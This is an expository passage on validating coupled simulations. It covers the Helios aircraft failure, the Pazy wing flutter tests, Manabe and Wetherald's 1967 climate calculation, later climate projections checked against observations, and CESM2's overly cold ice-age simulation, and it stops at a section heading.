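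The engineers also relied heavily on frequency-domain analysis, which calculates how an aircraft responds to steady vibration at each frequency. This method is efficient and often accurate, but it assumes the aircraft vibrates around a fixed shape. So it could not show the sequence of events on Helios, in which a gust bent the wing, the tips twisted, the elevators moved and the wing settled into a different shape.

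Noll and colleagues report that the linear analysis agreed fairly well with ASWing, another program the engineers used, for large gusts but missed the nonlinear response to small ones. The linear analysis estimated that gusts would affect the bending moment at the center about 15% more on the 2003 version than on the 2001 version. After the crash, analysts calculated the effect of a mild disturbance, with air sinking at 0.15 m/s at the center of the wing and rising at 0.15 m/s at the tips. It moved noticeably more lift outward on the 2003 version than on the 2001 version. A small gust can evidently cause large bending, so a small disturbance is not enough to make a small-deflection method safe.

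The spar does not seem to have been the source of the nonlinearity. A working group recalculated the structure with equations that remain valid for large deflections and found no conclusive nonlinear effect that could have contributed to the crash.

### Unexpected interaction or components beyond their limits

The prediction may have failed because sound components interacted in a way nobody expected, or because the engineers used some components outside their validity limits. The board mostly supports the first explanation. It judged the models of the atmosphere, aerodynamics, structure, propulsion and flight dynamics adequate, but the tools that combined them inadequate. Its best evidence is a calculation AeroVironment made during the investigation. The company ran these models with improved time-domain tools, which follow the aircraft from moment to moment, and predicted the persistent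 bending that the earlier tools had missed.

This evidence has weaknesses. AeroVironment already knew what had happened when it improved the tools. The board considered the component models adequate because they had predicted the instability at high bending, but that prediction tested the whole system, so errors in individual parts could have gone unnoticed. Two aerodynamics programs disagreed on whether the lift near the tips would shift forward or backward, and a forward shift tends to increase the bending. Another working group's model produced a gull-winged shape that nobody had seen in flight. The board also asked for better models of how gusts vary in space and time. Errors in the components may therefore have contributed, although the calculation with the improved tools suggests they were not the main problem.

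One component, the autopilot, did operate beyond its limits. It could stabilize the aircraft only when the wingtips were raised less than about 9 m. The engineers knew about this limit but wrongly expected the aircraft to stay within it, because their combined analysis was faulty. Relying on a combined analysis is also the weak point of Oliver and colleagues' check on component limits.

The linear approximation also had a validity limit, but that limit applied to how the engineers combined the components, not to any single component. The near-deductive argument for component checks assumes that modelers have coupled the components correctly, and for Helios they had not. The investigators could distinguish a faulty combination from faulty parts, which Lenhard and Winsberg doubt anyone can do for a climate model.

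The board's first recommendation was to develop time-domain methods that combine structures, aerodynamics, propulsion, controls and weather. Such a simulation repeats a short cycle many times:

1. Calculate the air loads for the current shape, speed and gust.
2. Work out how the autopilot moves the elevators in response.
3. Calculate how the wing bends and the aircraft moves over a fraction of a second.
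4. Start again with the new shape and speed.

The recommendation implies that engineers need evidence about the combined calculation as well as its components. So the board asked for new ground tests to validate the combined calculation, because no established ground vibration test could accurately calibrate models of such a large, flexible structure. It also asked for flight tests in smaller steps when a design changes a great deal. Flight tests remain necessary because each simulation follows only one sequence of gusts, and engineers could easily leave out the sequence that matters.

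### Tests of very flexible wings since Helios

The Pazy wing, a wind tunnel model from the Technion in Israel, is now the most widely used test case for this kind of coupling. It is 0.55 m long, and its tip can move sideways by about half that length as the wing bends. Researchers use it to study flutter, a vibration in which a wing's bending and twisting draw energy from the airflow.

In *Collaborative Pazy Wing Analyses for the Third Aeroelastic Prediction Workshop* (2024), Ritter, Hilger and colleagues found that the main flutter region moves to lower speeds as the steady airflow bends the wing further, so an analysis of the unbent wing could overestimate the safe speed. Several programs that calculated the vibration around the bent shape captured this effect very well. In the experiments in *Flutter Tests of the Pazy Wing* (2022), sustained oscillations began when the tip had moved by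 about 25% of the wing's length, at a speed that depended on the wing's angle to the air.

*Aeroelastic Validation of ExaWind for the Pazy Wing Wind Tunnel Experiment* (Matula, Yalla and colleagues, 2025) compares simulations with measurements in detail. The paper opened for public discussion in January 2026. ExaWind is a set of programs for simulating wind turbines. Its developers had already validated the airflow and structural programs separately, but wanted evidence that they also worked together. At every time step of the combined simulation, the airflow program passes the loads on the wing to the structural program, which returns the wing's new shape.

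The simulated steady bending agreed well with the measurements. Matula and colleagues ran simulations at several wind speeds to find where flutter starts. With the wing at 7° to the air, the vibration died out at 35 m/s, persisted at 37 m/s and grew without apparent limit at 40 m/s. At each of the three angles they tested, the measured onset lay between a simulated speed at which the wing was stable and one at which it fluttered, both within 7% of the onset. Where they also found a speed at which the vibration persisted without growing, that speed was within about 3% of the measured onset.

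The team chose the wind speeds to surround the known result, so these were not blind predictions. The first simulations also predicted less bending than was measured. The team had left out gravity, assuming it would hardly affect the sideways bending of a wing that stands upright in the tunnel, but further tests showed that it mattered. Both programs had passed their separate checks, but those checks could not detect a force missing from the combined model.

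The experiments also showed that flutter began at a different wind speed when the experimenters raised the speed gradually than when they lowered it. At some speeds, the wing's behavior therefore depends on what it was doing before. A linear analysis cannot reproduce this because it gives a single answer for each speed. A time-domain simulation can, but detailed ones require a lot of computation. Matula and colleagues needed about 48 hours on 560 processors to simulate two seconds of motion. A single pitch oscillation of Helios lasted more than eight seconds, although a larger, slower wing would allow longer time steps. Less detailed programs have also matched the Pazy measurements well and may be more practical for studying many gusts.

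Research groups are now extending these comparisons to other wings and conditions. *DPW-8/AePW-4 Mini Workshop* (2025) lists seven working groups for the drag and flexible-wing workshops that AIAA combined for 2026, including groups on static deformation, large deflections and buffet. The Pazy results cover only part of what went wrong on Helios, because the model is clamped at its base and has no autopilot. It tests how bending and air loads affect each other, but not how they combine with the pitching of a free-flying aircraft or the response of its controls.

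## Warming from carbon dioxide: the 1967 calculation and later projections

The Helios engineers had adequate models of the aircraft's parts but combined them badly. Until 1967, scientists calculating how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth had a similar problem. Between them they had described the main processes, but no single calculation included them all. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald then built a model that did. It had no winds, oceans or continents, yet Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, credit it with the first physically sound estimate of climate sensitivity. Manabe received a Nobel Prize in 2021, largely for this work.

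### A single column of air

The model represents the whole atmosphere as one column of air under average global conditions. Much of the sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Water vapor, carbon dioxide and ozone absorb part of this radiation and emit their own upward and downward.

If radiation were the only way for heat to move, the air near the ground would become so much warmer than the air above that it would rise. Manabe and Wetherald did not try to calculate the rising currents. They assumed that convection keeps the temperature from falling by more than 6.5°C per kilometer of height, which is close to the real average. The calculation repeats four steps:

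1. Work out how much radiation warms or cools each layer over a short time.
2. Wherever the temperature falls too steeply with height, move heat upward until it no longer does.
3. Update the water vapor in each layer.
4. Start again, until the column loses as much heat to space as it absorbs from the Sun.

The third step required choosing whether to hold absolute or relative humidity constant as the air warms. Absolute humidity is the amount of water vapor in the air, and relative humidity is that amount as a share of the most the air can hold. Warmer air can hold more vapor, so if relative humidity stays constant, the amount of vapor rises as the air warms. Because water vapor is a greenhouse gas, the extra vapor causes more warming.

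When Manabe and Wetherald doubled carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million in their model, the surface warmed by about 1.3°C with fixed absolute humidity and about 2.4°C with fixed relative humidity. With fixed relative humidity, halving carbon dioxide cooled the surface by 2.28°C, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021). The warming and cooling are similar in size because each doubling or halving changes the heat escaping to space by about the same amount.

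The model also predicted that adding carbon dioxide would cool the stratosphere, the layer above the reach of convection, because carbon dioxide there radiates heat to space. A brighter Sun would have warmed both the stratosphere and the surface, so stratospheric temperatures offered a way to tell whether carbon dioxide or the Sun was warming the surface.

Earlier attempts show why the combination mattered. In the 1930s and 1950s, Guy Callendar and Gilbert Plass treated radiation fairly well but ignored convection. Edward Hulburt included convection but had poor data on radiation. In 1963, Fritz Möller let water vapor increase with temperature and found that the warming depended enormously on the model's other assumptions. He concluded that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change "becomes very questionable", as Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

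Möller had balanced the heat gained and lost at the surface without accounting for changes in convection. A surface that becomes warmer than the air above it quickly loses the extra heat to that air. The surface and the lower atmosphere therefore warm together, by an amount that depends on the balance at the top of the atmosphere. Once Manabe and Wetherald included this heat exchange, the extreme sensitivity disappeared.

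### How well each component was known

Radiation was the best-tested component of the 1967 calculation. Each gas absorbs infrared at particular wavelengths, which physicists measure by passing radiation through a sample. Carbon dioxide in the air has not reached 600 parts per million since measurements began. But the radiation calculation depends on the amount of gas along the path, its pressure and its temperature, and a laboratory can test larger amounts than any projection requires. This component therefore stays within its tested range even when the planet enters new conditions.

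Measurements outside the laboratory have since confirmed the effect. Between 2000 and 2010, instruments on the ground in Oklahoma and Alaska measured infrared radiation coming down from clear skies, and the part due to carbon dioxide increased by about 0.2 watts per square meter (W/m²). Satellite measurements showed that less heat escaped to space in 1997 than in 1970 at wavelengths that carbon dioxide and methane absorb.

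The treatment of convection was much cruder, but the result does not depend on its details. An extra degree of difference between surface and air temperatures increases the heat flow between them about ten times as much as a degree of warming in both increases the heat loss to space, so a large difference cannot last. Jeevanjee and colleagues also describe where this reasoning fails. Thick smoke after a nuclear war could absorb sunlight high in the air and stop most convection. Surface and air temperatures are also only weakly linked in polar winters and in tropical regions where cold water rises to the ocean surface, because a cool surface under warmer air produces little convection.

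Fixed relative humidity was the least certain assumption. Manabe and Wetherald supported it with the seasons, since relative humidity changes only modestly between summer and winter. Later work gave a physical explanation. Air loses water as rain or snow when it passes through a cold place, then keeps what remains as it moves somewhere warmer. Its relative humidity is therefore roughly

(most vapor the air could hold at the cold place) / (most it can hold now)

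*On the relative humidity of the atmosphere* (2025) works through an example in which the cold place is at 240 K and the air is now at 260 K. If both warm by 1 K, the numerator of the relative humidity fraction rises by about 9.4% and the denominator by about 8.0%. The amount of vapor rises considerably, but relative humidity changes by only 1.4% of its value. This result assumes that the warming is moderate and even, and that the air follows the same paths as before.

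Jeevanjee and colleagues list tests of the assumption, including water vapor's response to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, observed trends in the tropics, and several generations of three-dimensional models. Satellites and other instruments have also recorded the predicted cooling of the stratosphere. Ozone loss causes most of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, so the upper stratosphere provides a clearer test.

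The 1967 model gave 2.9°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide under a cloudless sky, close to today's central estimate of 3°C, but the agreement was partly luck. The model left out the additional warming from changes in clouds and from melting snow and ice, and errors in its radiation calculation, which Manabe corrected in 1971, happened to make up for the omission.

*Dependence of Earth's Thermal Radiation on Five Most Abundant Greenhouse Gases* (2020) compares clear-sky calculations by up to four groups, which helps identify where the uncertainty is.

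| Assumptions | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Fixed absolute humidity, temperature falls 6.5°C per km | 1.3–1.4°C |
| Fixed relative humidity, temperature falls 6.5°C per km | 2.2–2.9°C |
| Fixed relative humidity, temperature falls as in rising moist air | 1.8–2.2°C |

The calculations hardly differ when absolute humidity is fixed, but they differ more when water vapor can respond. The value in the last row is lower because moist convection warms the upper air more than the surface, and warmer upper air loses more heat to space.

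### The energy-balance sum

A short formula separates the direct effect of carbon dioxide from the feedbacks:

ΔT = F/λ

Here ΔT is the eventual warming, and λ is the additional heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. The forcing, F, is the amount by which the extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space before the surface has warmed. For doubled carbon dioxide, F is about 3.9 W/m².

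If the planet warms and nothing else changes, λ is about 3.2 W/m² per degree. This follows mainly from the law that warmer objects radiate more heat. The warming is then 3.9/3.2, or 1.2°C. Science of Doom's *Global temperature change from doubling CO2* (2019) notes that this calculation does not require a model of turbulent air and ocean currents.

Feedbacks make λ smaller because warming causes changes that reduce the heat that escapes or increase the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The IPCC puts the combined effect of water vapor and the changing temperature profile at about 1.3 W/m² per degree.

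| What responds to the warming | λ (W/m² per °C) | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 3.2 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapor and the temperature profile too | 1.9 | 2.1°C |
| Snow, ice and clouds too | 1.3 | 3.0°C |

The first row is well established, and theory and observation both strongly support the water vapor effect in the second. The third is much less certain, mainly because of clouds.

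The formula has the same form as the one for the Helios wing, where feedback from the air loads reduced the effective stiffness. In both cases, feedbacks amplify one another. In the table, snow, ice and clouds reduce λ by 0.6. This would raise the warming only from 1.2 to 1.5°C if water vapor did not respond, but it adds almost 1°C when the water vapor feedback is also acting.

For the same reason, an error in λ changes the predicted warming more when λ is small. If the true λ is 0.3 lower than estimated, the warming is 1.3°C instead of 1.2°C for an estimate of 3.2, but 3.9°C instead of 3.0°C for an estimate of 1.3. A modest mistake about clouds can therefore change the result greatly, even when the radiation calculation is correct.

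Applying the formula to larger warming also assumes that λ stays constant. The 1967 model gives some reason to expect this, because with relative humidity fixed, the heat escaping to space rises almost linearly with surface temperature, whereas the radiation from a simple warm object would rise with the fourth power of its temperature. The model held clouds fixed, so this result does not account for changes in them.

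### Seventeen projections tested against later warming

Scientists began publishing projections of future temperature soon after 1967. Many early projections combined a climate sensitivity from a model like Manabe and Wetherald's with a forecast of carbon dioxide. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

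Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that they differed from the observed warming by no more than the uncertainty. Four predicted too much warming and three too little. But each projection combined a forecast of how people would change the atmosphere with a forecast of how the climate would respond. Even a perfect climate model would predict the wrong temperature if it were given the wrong emissions. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some projections assumed carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020, which it did not.

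Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

The factor of 3.7 is the study's forcing for doubled carbon dioxide, and it converts the result to degrees. Suppose a model predicted 0.8°C of warming from a forcing of 2 W/m², but the forcing grew by only 1.5 W/m² and the Earth warmed by 0.6°C. The implied response is 1.5°C in both cases, so the model represented the climate correctly. Its temperature forecast was a third too high because the assumed emissions were too high.

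After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example of the improvement is the projection James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which the modelers considered the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves the predicted warming per unit of forcing about 20% too high, which is within the uncertainty.

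The correction also showed that some successful projections had depended on luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds fully to a forcing at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and made their response too strong. But they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors partly canceled. For this reason, a 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell was consistent with the observed temperatures but failed the corrected test.

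Fourteen out of 17 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The tests are not independent, since Hansen's 1988 model accounts for three of the projections and an earlier Hansen model for two. The forcing is also uncertain, largely because of aerosols, which widens the range of results that count as consistent. The study also gives each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, which brought some projections much closer to observations but moved others further away.

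The test also works only when forcing changes fairly steadily. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stops growing after 2000, but the modeled Earth keeps warming because the oceans respond slowly. Dividing the warming by the forcing then gives a misleadingly high response, so the scenario fails the test even though two others from the same model pass.

Still, modelers can only adjust a model to match temperatures they already know, so nobody could have adjusted a 1970 model to match the temperatures of 2000. The early projections are especially impressive because the evidence for warming was weak at the time, and many scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

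### The comparison up to 2026

Modeling centers now run the same scenarios through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Hausfather compared the last three generations of CMIP models with observations in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, published in December 2025. The filtered group in the table leaves out models whose response to carbon dioxide is outside the range the IPCC considers likely.

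| Models | Date of runs | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Warming in roughly the last two decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | About 2004 | About the same | Observations above nearly all models |
| CMIP5 | About 2011 | About 10% faster | Observations above nearly all models |
| CMIP6, all | About 2020 | About 23% faster | Observations close to the average |
| CMIP6, filtered | About 2020 | Similar to CMIP5 | Observations within the range |

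The comparison since 1970 is only partly a test of prediction, because the three generations of models used measured greenhouse gases and other influences on climate up to 2000, 2005 and 2014. The years after those dates are a stricter test, and the two older generations have underestimated the warming in them.

Temperatures rose by about 0.4°C per decade over the 15 years to 2025. Some of this warming was probably natural. The period began during La Niña, the cool phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, and the warm phase, El Niño, raised temperatures in 2024. Hausfather and others estimate the human contribution at about 0.27°C per decade, which fits the filtered models well. Between 1998 and 2012, by contrast, warming seemed slower than the models predicted. Much of that gap later disappeared as natural conditions changed and scientists corrected errors in ocean measurements.

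RealClimate (2026) accepts recent statistical evidence that the warming has accelerated, given the assumptions behind it. The blog considers two possible kinds of explanation, a decline in pollution that cools the climate and feedbacks that are stronger than expected. The first would partly reflect an error in the forcing and the second an error in the physics, so this comparison also needs the correction that Hausfather and colleagues applied to older projections. The correction is harder to apply over a short period because the uncertainty about aerosols is large compared with the total change.

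November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, the first month above 2°C in a record that starts in 1940. It beat the previous record by 0.27°C (Hausfather, *The first month above 2C*, 2026). According to Scripps News' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026), many climate models had not projected such warmth for another seven or eight years. But a record El Niño contributed to it. El Niños occur at random times in climate models, and averaging many runs smooths them out, so one month during a record event is a poor test of the long-term trend.

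Estimates that remove natural variation are more informative. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) estimates human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. The averages of the CMIP3 and CMIP5 models also pass 1.5°C around 2030.

### The wrong pattern in the Pacific

Early models also correctly predicted some of the geography of warming, such as land warming faster than the ocean and the Arctic faster than the tropics (The Invading Sea, 2025). The largest recent mismatch between models and observations is in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. From about 1980 to the early 2020s, the western tropical Pacific warmed, but parts of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean warmed very little or cooled. Most climate models simulated warming in all these regions, and few of their runs reproduced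 a contrast as strong as the observed one.

Global averages hide this problem. In RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, the filtered CMIP6 models match the observed rise in average sea surface temperature since 1979 very well. But models can match the average even if they show too much warming in one region and too little in another, much as errors at the two ends of a wing partly canceled in the lift calculations.

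The pattern of warming matters because it changes λ. Air rises over the warm western Pacific and spreads its heat through the upper air of the whole tropics. In the east, cold water rises from below and keeps the surface cool, so this is one of the regions where the surface and the air above it are only weakly linked. When the west warms and the east does not, warm air lies over the cool eastern water and traps moisture near the surface, which helps form low clouds that reflect sunlight. The planet then loses more heat per degree of warming than it would if the east had warmed too.

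To find the source of the error, researchers test the model's components separately. A full climate model calculates the atmosphere and ocean together, each affecting the other. In an atmosphere-only run, researchers replace the calculated ocean with observed sea temperatures. If the simulated winds, clouds and escaping heat still disagree with observations, the error is in the atmosphere component. If they agree, the error is more likely in how the full model produces its sea temperatures.

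The results mostly support the second possibility. When given observed sea temperatures, the models' atmosphere components reproduce much of the strengthening of the Pacific trade winds and much of the variation in heat loss that satellites have measured since 2000. They also simulate more heat loss per degree of warming than the same models do in long-term simulations of rising carbon dioxide, as the cloud explanation predicts.

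These runs cannot rule out every error in the atmosphere component, because their sea temperatures are fixed at observed values. If the component made the trade winds too weak or let too much sunlight reach the eastern Pacific, the water there would warm in the full model but not in an atmosphere-only run. The atmosphere calculation can therefore look right in isolation and still cause problems when the components are coupled, as on Helios.

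Researchers have proposed several causes for the mismatch:

- An unusually strong natural fluctuation may have produced the observed pattern.
- The models may make the eastern Pacific respond wrongly, perhaps because their cold water there is in the wrong place.
- Meltwater from Antarctica, which most models leave out, may have cooled the Southern Ocean.
- The effects of aerosols or of the ozone hole may be wrong.

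If the pattern is temporary, the eastern Pacific will eventually warm, its low clouds will thin and λ will fall. Suppose λ has been 1.8 in recent decades but will be 1.3 in the long run. Someone who calculated climate sensitivity from recent warming would get 3.9/1.8, or 2.2°C, instead of the correct 3.0°C, and would therefore underestimate future warming.

If the pattern is a lasting response to greenhouse gases, global warming could be slower than the models project. Regional projections would then be wrong for much longer, because the contrast across the Pacific affects rainfall and storms far beyond that ocean. The El Niño of 2026 has warmed the eastern Pacific, but such events usually last about a year, so we can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

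### Whether past success supports a projection

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues argue in their 2007 paper *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* that the record of past projections cannot confirm new ones, although many people trust new projections because of that record. Modelers replace a climate model long before anyone can check its projections. Observations of past climate don't fill the gap, because they already guided the model's development. The future will also have greenhouse gas levels for which no precise observations exist. In their view, a model's reliability for the twentieth century, even if known, would not demonstrate its reliability for the twenty-first.

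They compare the problem to a driver who has spent a lifetime in Spain and then visits South Africa. The driver might expect different speed limits but fail to imagine that people drive on the left.

They mainly criticize the practice of giving more weight to models that fit past observations better. All the models they consider differ from observations by far more than chance can explain. A weighting scheme might favor a model five standard errors from the observations over one seven away, although neither is realistic. They also doubled carbon dioxide in 408 versions of one model, and the resulting change in Mediterranean winter rainfall ranged from a 28% decrease to a 20% increase.

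They also do not treat the share of model versions that give a certain result as its probability, because that share depends on which numbers the modeler chooses to vary. One of the adjustable numbers in the model is the speed at which ice falls through clouds. A modeler could equally well specify how long the ice stays in the cloud, which is proportional to one divided by the speed, without changing the physics. If the speed can be anywhere from 1 to 4, evenly spaced speeds put half of the runs above 2.5, while evenly spaced times give half of the runs speeds below 1.6.

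Defenders of weighting have tested it by treating one model as the real Earth and using the others to predict its future. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that some weighting methods passed such tests. It also gives the standard objection that all models share certain limitations. These tests cannot reveal an error common to all the models, such as the wrong Pacific pattern.

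Scientists have recently disagreed about which climate models to trust, and the ranking depends on the years and quantities they choose to compare. The full CMIP6 group of models overestimated the rate of warming since 1970 but did better than older models over the last two decades. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) describes a new way of grading models that favors some of the "hot" models other scientists had set aside. On that basis, existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C. A good fit to past observations does not show which choice of years and quantities is right for projecting warming in 2100.

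Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) argue in *Building confidence in climate model projections* that scientists need support from background knowledge, in addition to a model's fit to observations, before they can rely on its projections. The model should represent the processes that will matter in the future, and there should be independent reasons, such as well-tested theory, to think it represents them properly. Fit, agreement between models and background knowledge each give a reason for confidence in a projection, though the paper doesn't claim that together they prove it right. It recommends that scientists state openly how these reasons combine.

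Knutti and colleagues (2017) also hold that confidence must come from understanding the processes, since nobody knows how to turn a score for past performance into a measure of future skill. The 1967 calculation is a good example, because its prediction of warming rests on measured absorption of radiation, the conservation of energy and an explanation of why relative humidity changes little.

Stainforth and colleagues are closer to this position than their argument first suggests. They accept physical understanding as a source of confidence, and they consider projections of global average temperature better supported than almost any others because simple energy-balance calculations give consistent results. They would also exclude a model whose result depends mainly on a process that its design cannot represent. Applying this validity limit requires knowledge of the model's components. The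 remaining disagreement is about how much detail and precision scientists can justify.

In 2009, a British government project published probabilities for future local weather on a 25 km grid. Under medium emissions, its central estimate was that London's summer rainfall would fall by 20 to 30% later in the century. The underlying global model had grid boxes almost 300 km wide at 45° latitude. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, accept that the planet will warm, that land will warm faster than ocean and that high latitudes will warm most. But they reject the local probabilities as a basis for decisions, because statistical processing cannot be expected to correct errors that all the global models share.

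### The comparison with aircraft codes

David Young, a mathematician who worked on airflow calculations at Boeing, makes a different criticism. In *"Colorful fluid dynamics" and overconfidence in global climate models*, he argues that climate models solve a harder problem than aircraft programs and have been tested far less. Validating one aircraft program took 50 to 100 person-years, in a field where engineers usually had good measurements. Even then, they could trust the program only for the kinds of flow they had tested.

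Climate models, by contrast, have coarse grids and many uncertain parameterizations. Young believes that the resulting numerical errors are larger than the changes in energy flow that cause global warming. Tuning such a model to match observations may only make large errors cancel, as can happen in lift calculations for landing wings. Young therefore expects climate models to perform well only on the quantities used to tune them and closely related ones.

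Young's examples of poor performance by climate models include the pattern of sea surface temperatures. Young suggests that this failure explains why the models give higher sensitivities than estimates based on recent warming. Most climate scientists would agree that the failure and the difference in sensitivity are connected. But if the recent pattern is temporary, the estimates based on recent warming are too low.

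Several replies weaken the comparison. The atmosphere components of climate models originally came from weather forecasting, as Stainforth and colleagues note, so forecasters have tested the fast processes in these components against new observations every day. Young's criticism applies much better to slow processes, such as changes in the deep ocean, which have had no such test.

Modelers also calculate warming by subtracting the temperature in a run with normal carbon dioxide from the temperature in a run with more. Any error that is the same in both runs cancels, just as errors in total lift can cancel when engineers compute a trend. The subtraction does not fully remove errors that change as the climate warms, which may include errors in cloud formulas.

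The more basic reply is that predicting global warming does not require solving the equations of airflow. Manabe and Wetherald's model had no wind, and many of the successful early projections used only an energy balance. Young concedes part of this. Modelers tune their models to balance the radiation at the top of the atmosphere, and if a model also conserves energy and its oceans absorb about the right amount of heat, its average temperature should be roughly right. Young does not think this success extends to rainfall, clouds or regional change.

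A reader of the article, Horatio Wildman, called this argument very strong rather than merely plausible, because scientists are highly confident about the laws of radiation. Young answered that these laws have little practical value without the climate sensitivity, which depends on complex feedbacks, and that 40 years of research had hardly narrowed the estimates of it. The claim about the estimates was already out of date when Young made it in 2022, because the IPCC had halved the width of its range, from 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990 to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

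The first claim is harder to dismiss, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from clouds. Young cites research in which modelers could produce a wide range of sensitivities by choosing different plausible values for the parameters in their cloud formulas.

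## Clouds in the CESM2 climate model: a good fit today, too much cooling in the ice age

Modelers can often reproduce the recent climate with more than one set of cloud formulas, so they need a harder test to choose between them. One such test is to simulate the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. CESM2, a climate model developed under the leadership of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), matched the warming of the twentieth century well but made the ice age far too cold. Scientists traced much of the error to two details of its cloud formulas, although some philosophers had argued that the parts of such a model are too entangled for anyone to tell which one causes an error.

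### How clouds amplify or damp warming

Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared radiation. Low clouds cool it overall because they are bright and their tops, which are nearly as warm as the surface, radiate almost as much heat to space as the surface would. High, thin clouds warm it overall because they let most sunlight through and their very cold tops radiate little heat to space.

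Cloud feedback is the change in the planet's energy balance as clouds respond to one degree of warming. If low clouds shrink, the Earth absorbs more sunlight and warms further, but it warms less if they spread or become brighter.

Cloud droplets can stay liquid far below 0°C. They usually freeze only when a particle such as a grain of dust gives ice something to form on, a process called ice nucleation. Many clouds over the Southern Ocean contain both ice and this "supercooled" liquid. The balance between the two matters because, for the same amount of water, liquid reflects more sunlight, since its droplets are smaller and more numerous than ice crystals. Ice also falls out of the cloud sooner. When the climate warms, liquid replaces some of the ice, so the clouds become brighter and last longer, which reduces the warming.

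The size of this effect depends on how much ice the clouds start with. Suppose the water in a cloud is 70% ice in one model and 30% in another, and warming turns a tenth of the ice to liquid. The liquid share rises by 7 percentage points in the first model and 3 in the second. A model with too much ice in its present clouds will therefore tend to underestimate future warming. Many older models had this fault over the Southern Ocean, and modelers expected that correcting it would raise the models' climate sensitivity.

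### A more sensitive generation of models

*Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) examined 27 models from the newest generation. Their climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and ten exceeded 4.5°C. The previous generation's ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C.

Even these numbers are extrapolations. Modelers abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide in a model and run it for 150 years, which is too short for the deep ocean to adjust. They plot the remaining energy imbalance against the warming so far, fit a straight line, and extend it to zero imbalance. Halving the warming at that point gives the estimate for doubled carbon dioxide. In many models the points bend away from the line as warming continues, so this method generally underestimates the eventual warming.

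The average sensitivity rose from 3.3°C in the old models to 3.9°C in the new ones, which is not a statistically significant increase for so few independent modeling centers. Most of the increase came from low clouds outside the tropics, which shrank more and gained less water in the new models as the climate warmed. Clouds outside the tropics contributed about 0.4°C to the average warming in the new models and 0.1°C in the old ones.

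Zelinka and colleagues found part of the difference between the older and newer models in simulations of the preindustrial climate, with no added carbon dioxide. When the sea surface in the southern oceans was naturally warmer than usual, low clouds in the older models spread and held more water, but those in the newer models hardly responded. This is probably because the newer models' clouds already contain more supercooled liquid.

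This made the high sensitivities hard to dismiss, since they seemed to result from more realistic simulation of clouds. But Zelinka and colleagues also warned that a better cloud formula might expose errors in other feedbacks that the old formula had hidden. They suggested checking how well the sensitive models simulate past climates.

### CESM2 and the ice age

Earlier versions of CESM had sensitivities of 2 to 4°C. For CESM2, which NCAR released in 2018, the developers replaced several cloud schemes (groups of related formulas). A single new scheme covered turbulence, shallow convection and low clouds. The new microphysics scheme, which calculates how droplets and ice particles grow and fall, tracked rain and snow in more detail. A new ice-nucleation scheme made freezing depend on temperature and the aerosols present. The developers also adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds to make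 the model match twentieth-century temperatures.

CESM2 fit the present-day climate very well. It reproduced the overall warming of the twentieth century, did better than its predecessor in many comparisons with observations, and largely corrected the shortage of supercooled liquid over the Southern Ocean. But its climate sensitivity rose to 5.3°C. Andrew Gettelman, who led the study of this increase, told NCAR's news service that the team was concerned something could be wrong in the model. According to PNNL (2020), a US government laboratory, the increase came mainly from a combination of relatively small changes to how the model represents cloud microphysics and the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

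The ice age is a demanding test because the forcing was so large. By one estimate, made with an earlier version of CESM, the ice sheets and lower levels of greenhouse gases reduced the energy the planet retained by about 6 W/m². That is about one and a half times the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction. Geological evidence, such as the chemistry of shells on the sea floor, indicates that the planet was about 5.6°C colder than it was just before industrialization, with a 95% range of 4.4 to 6.8°C. CESM2 simulated a cooling of more than 11°C.

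### Finding the fault

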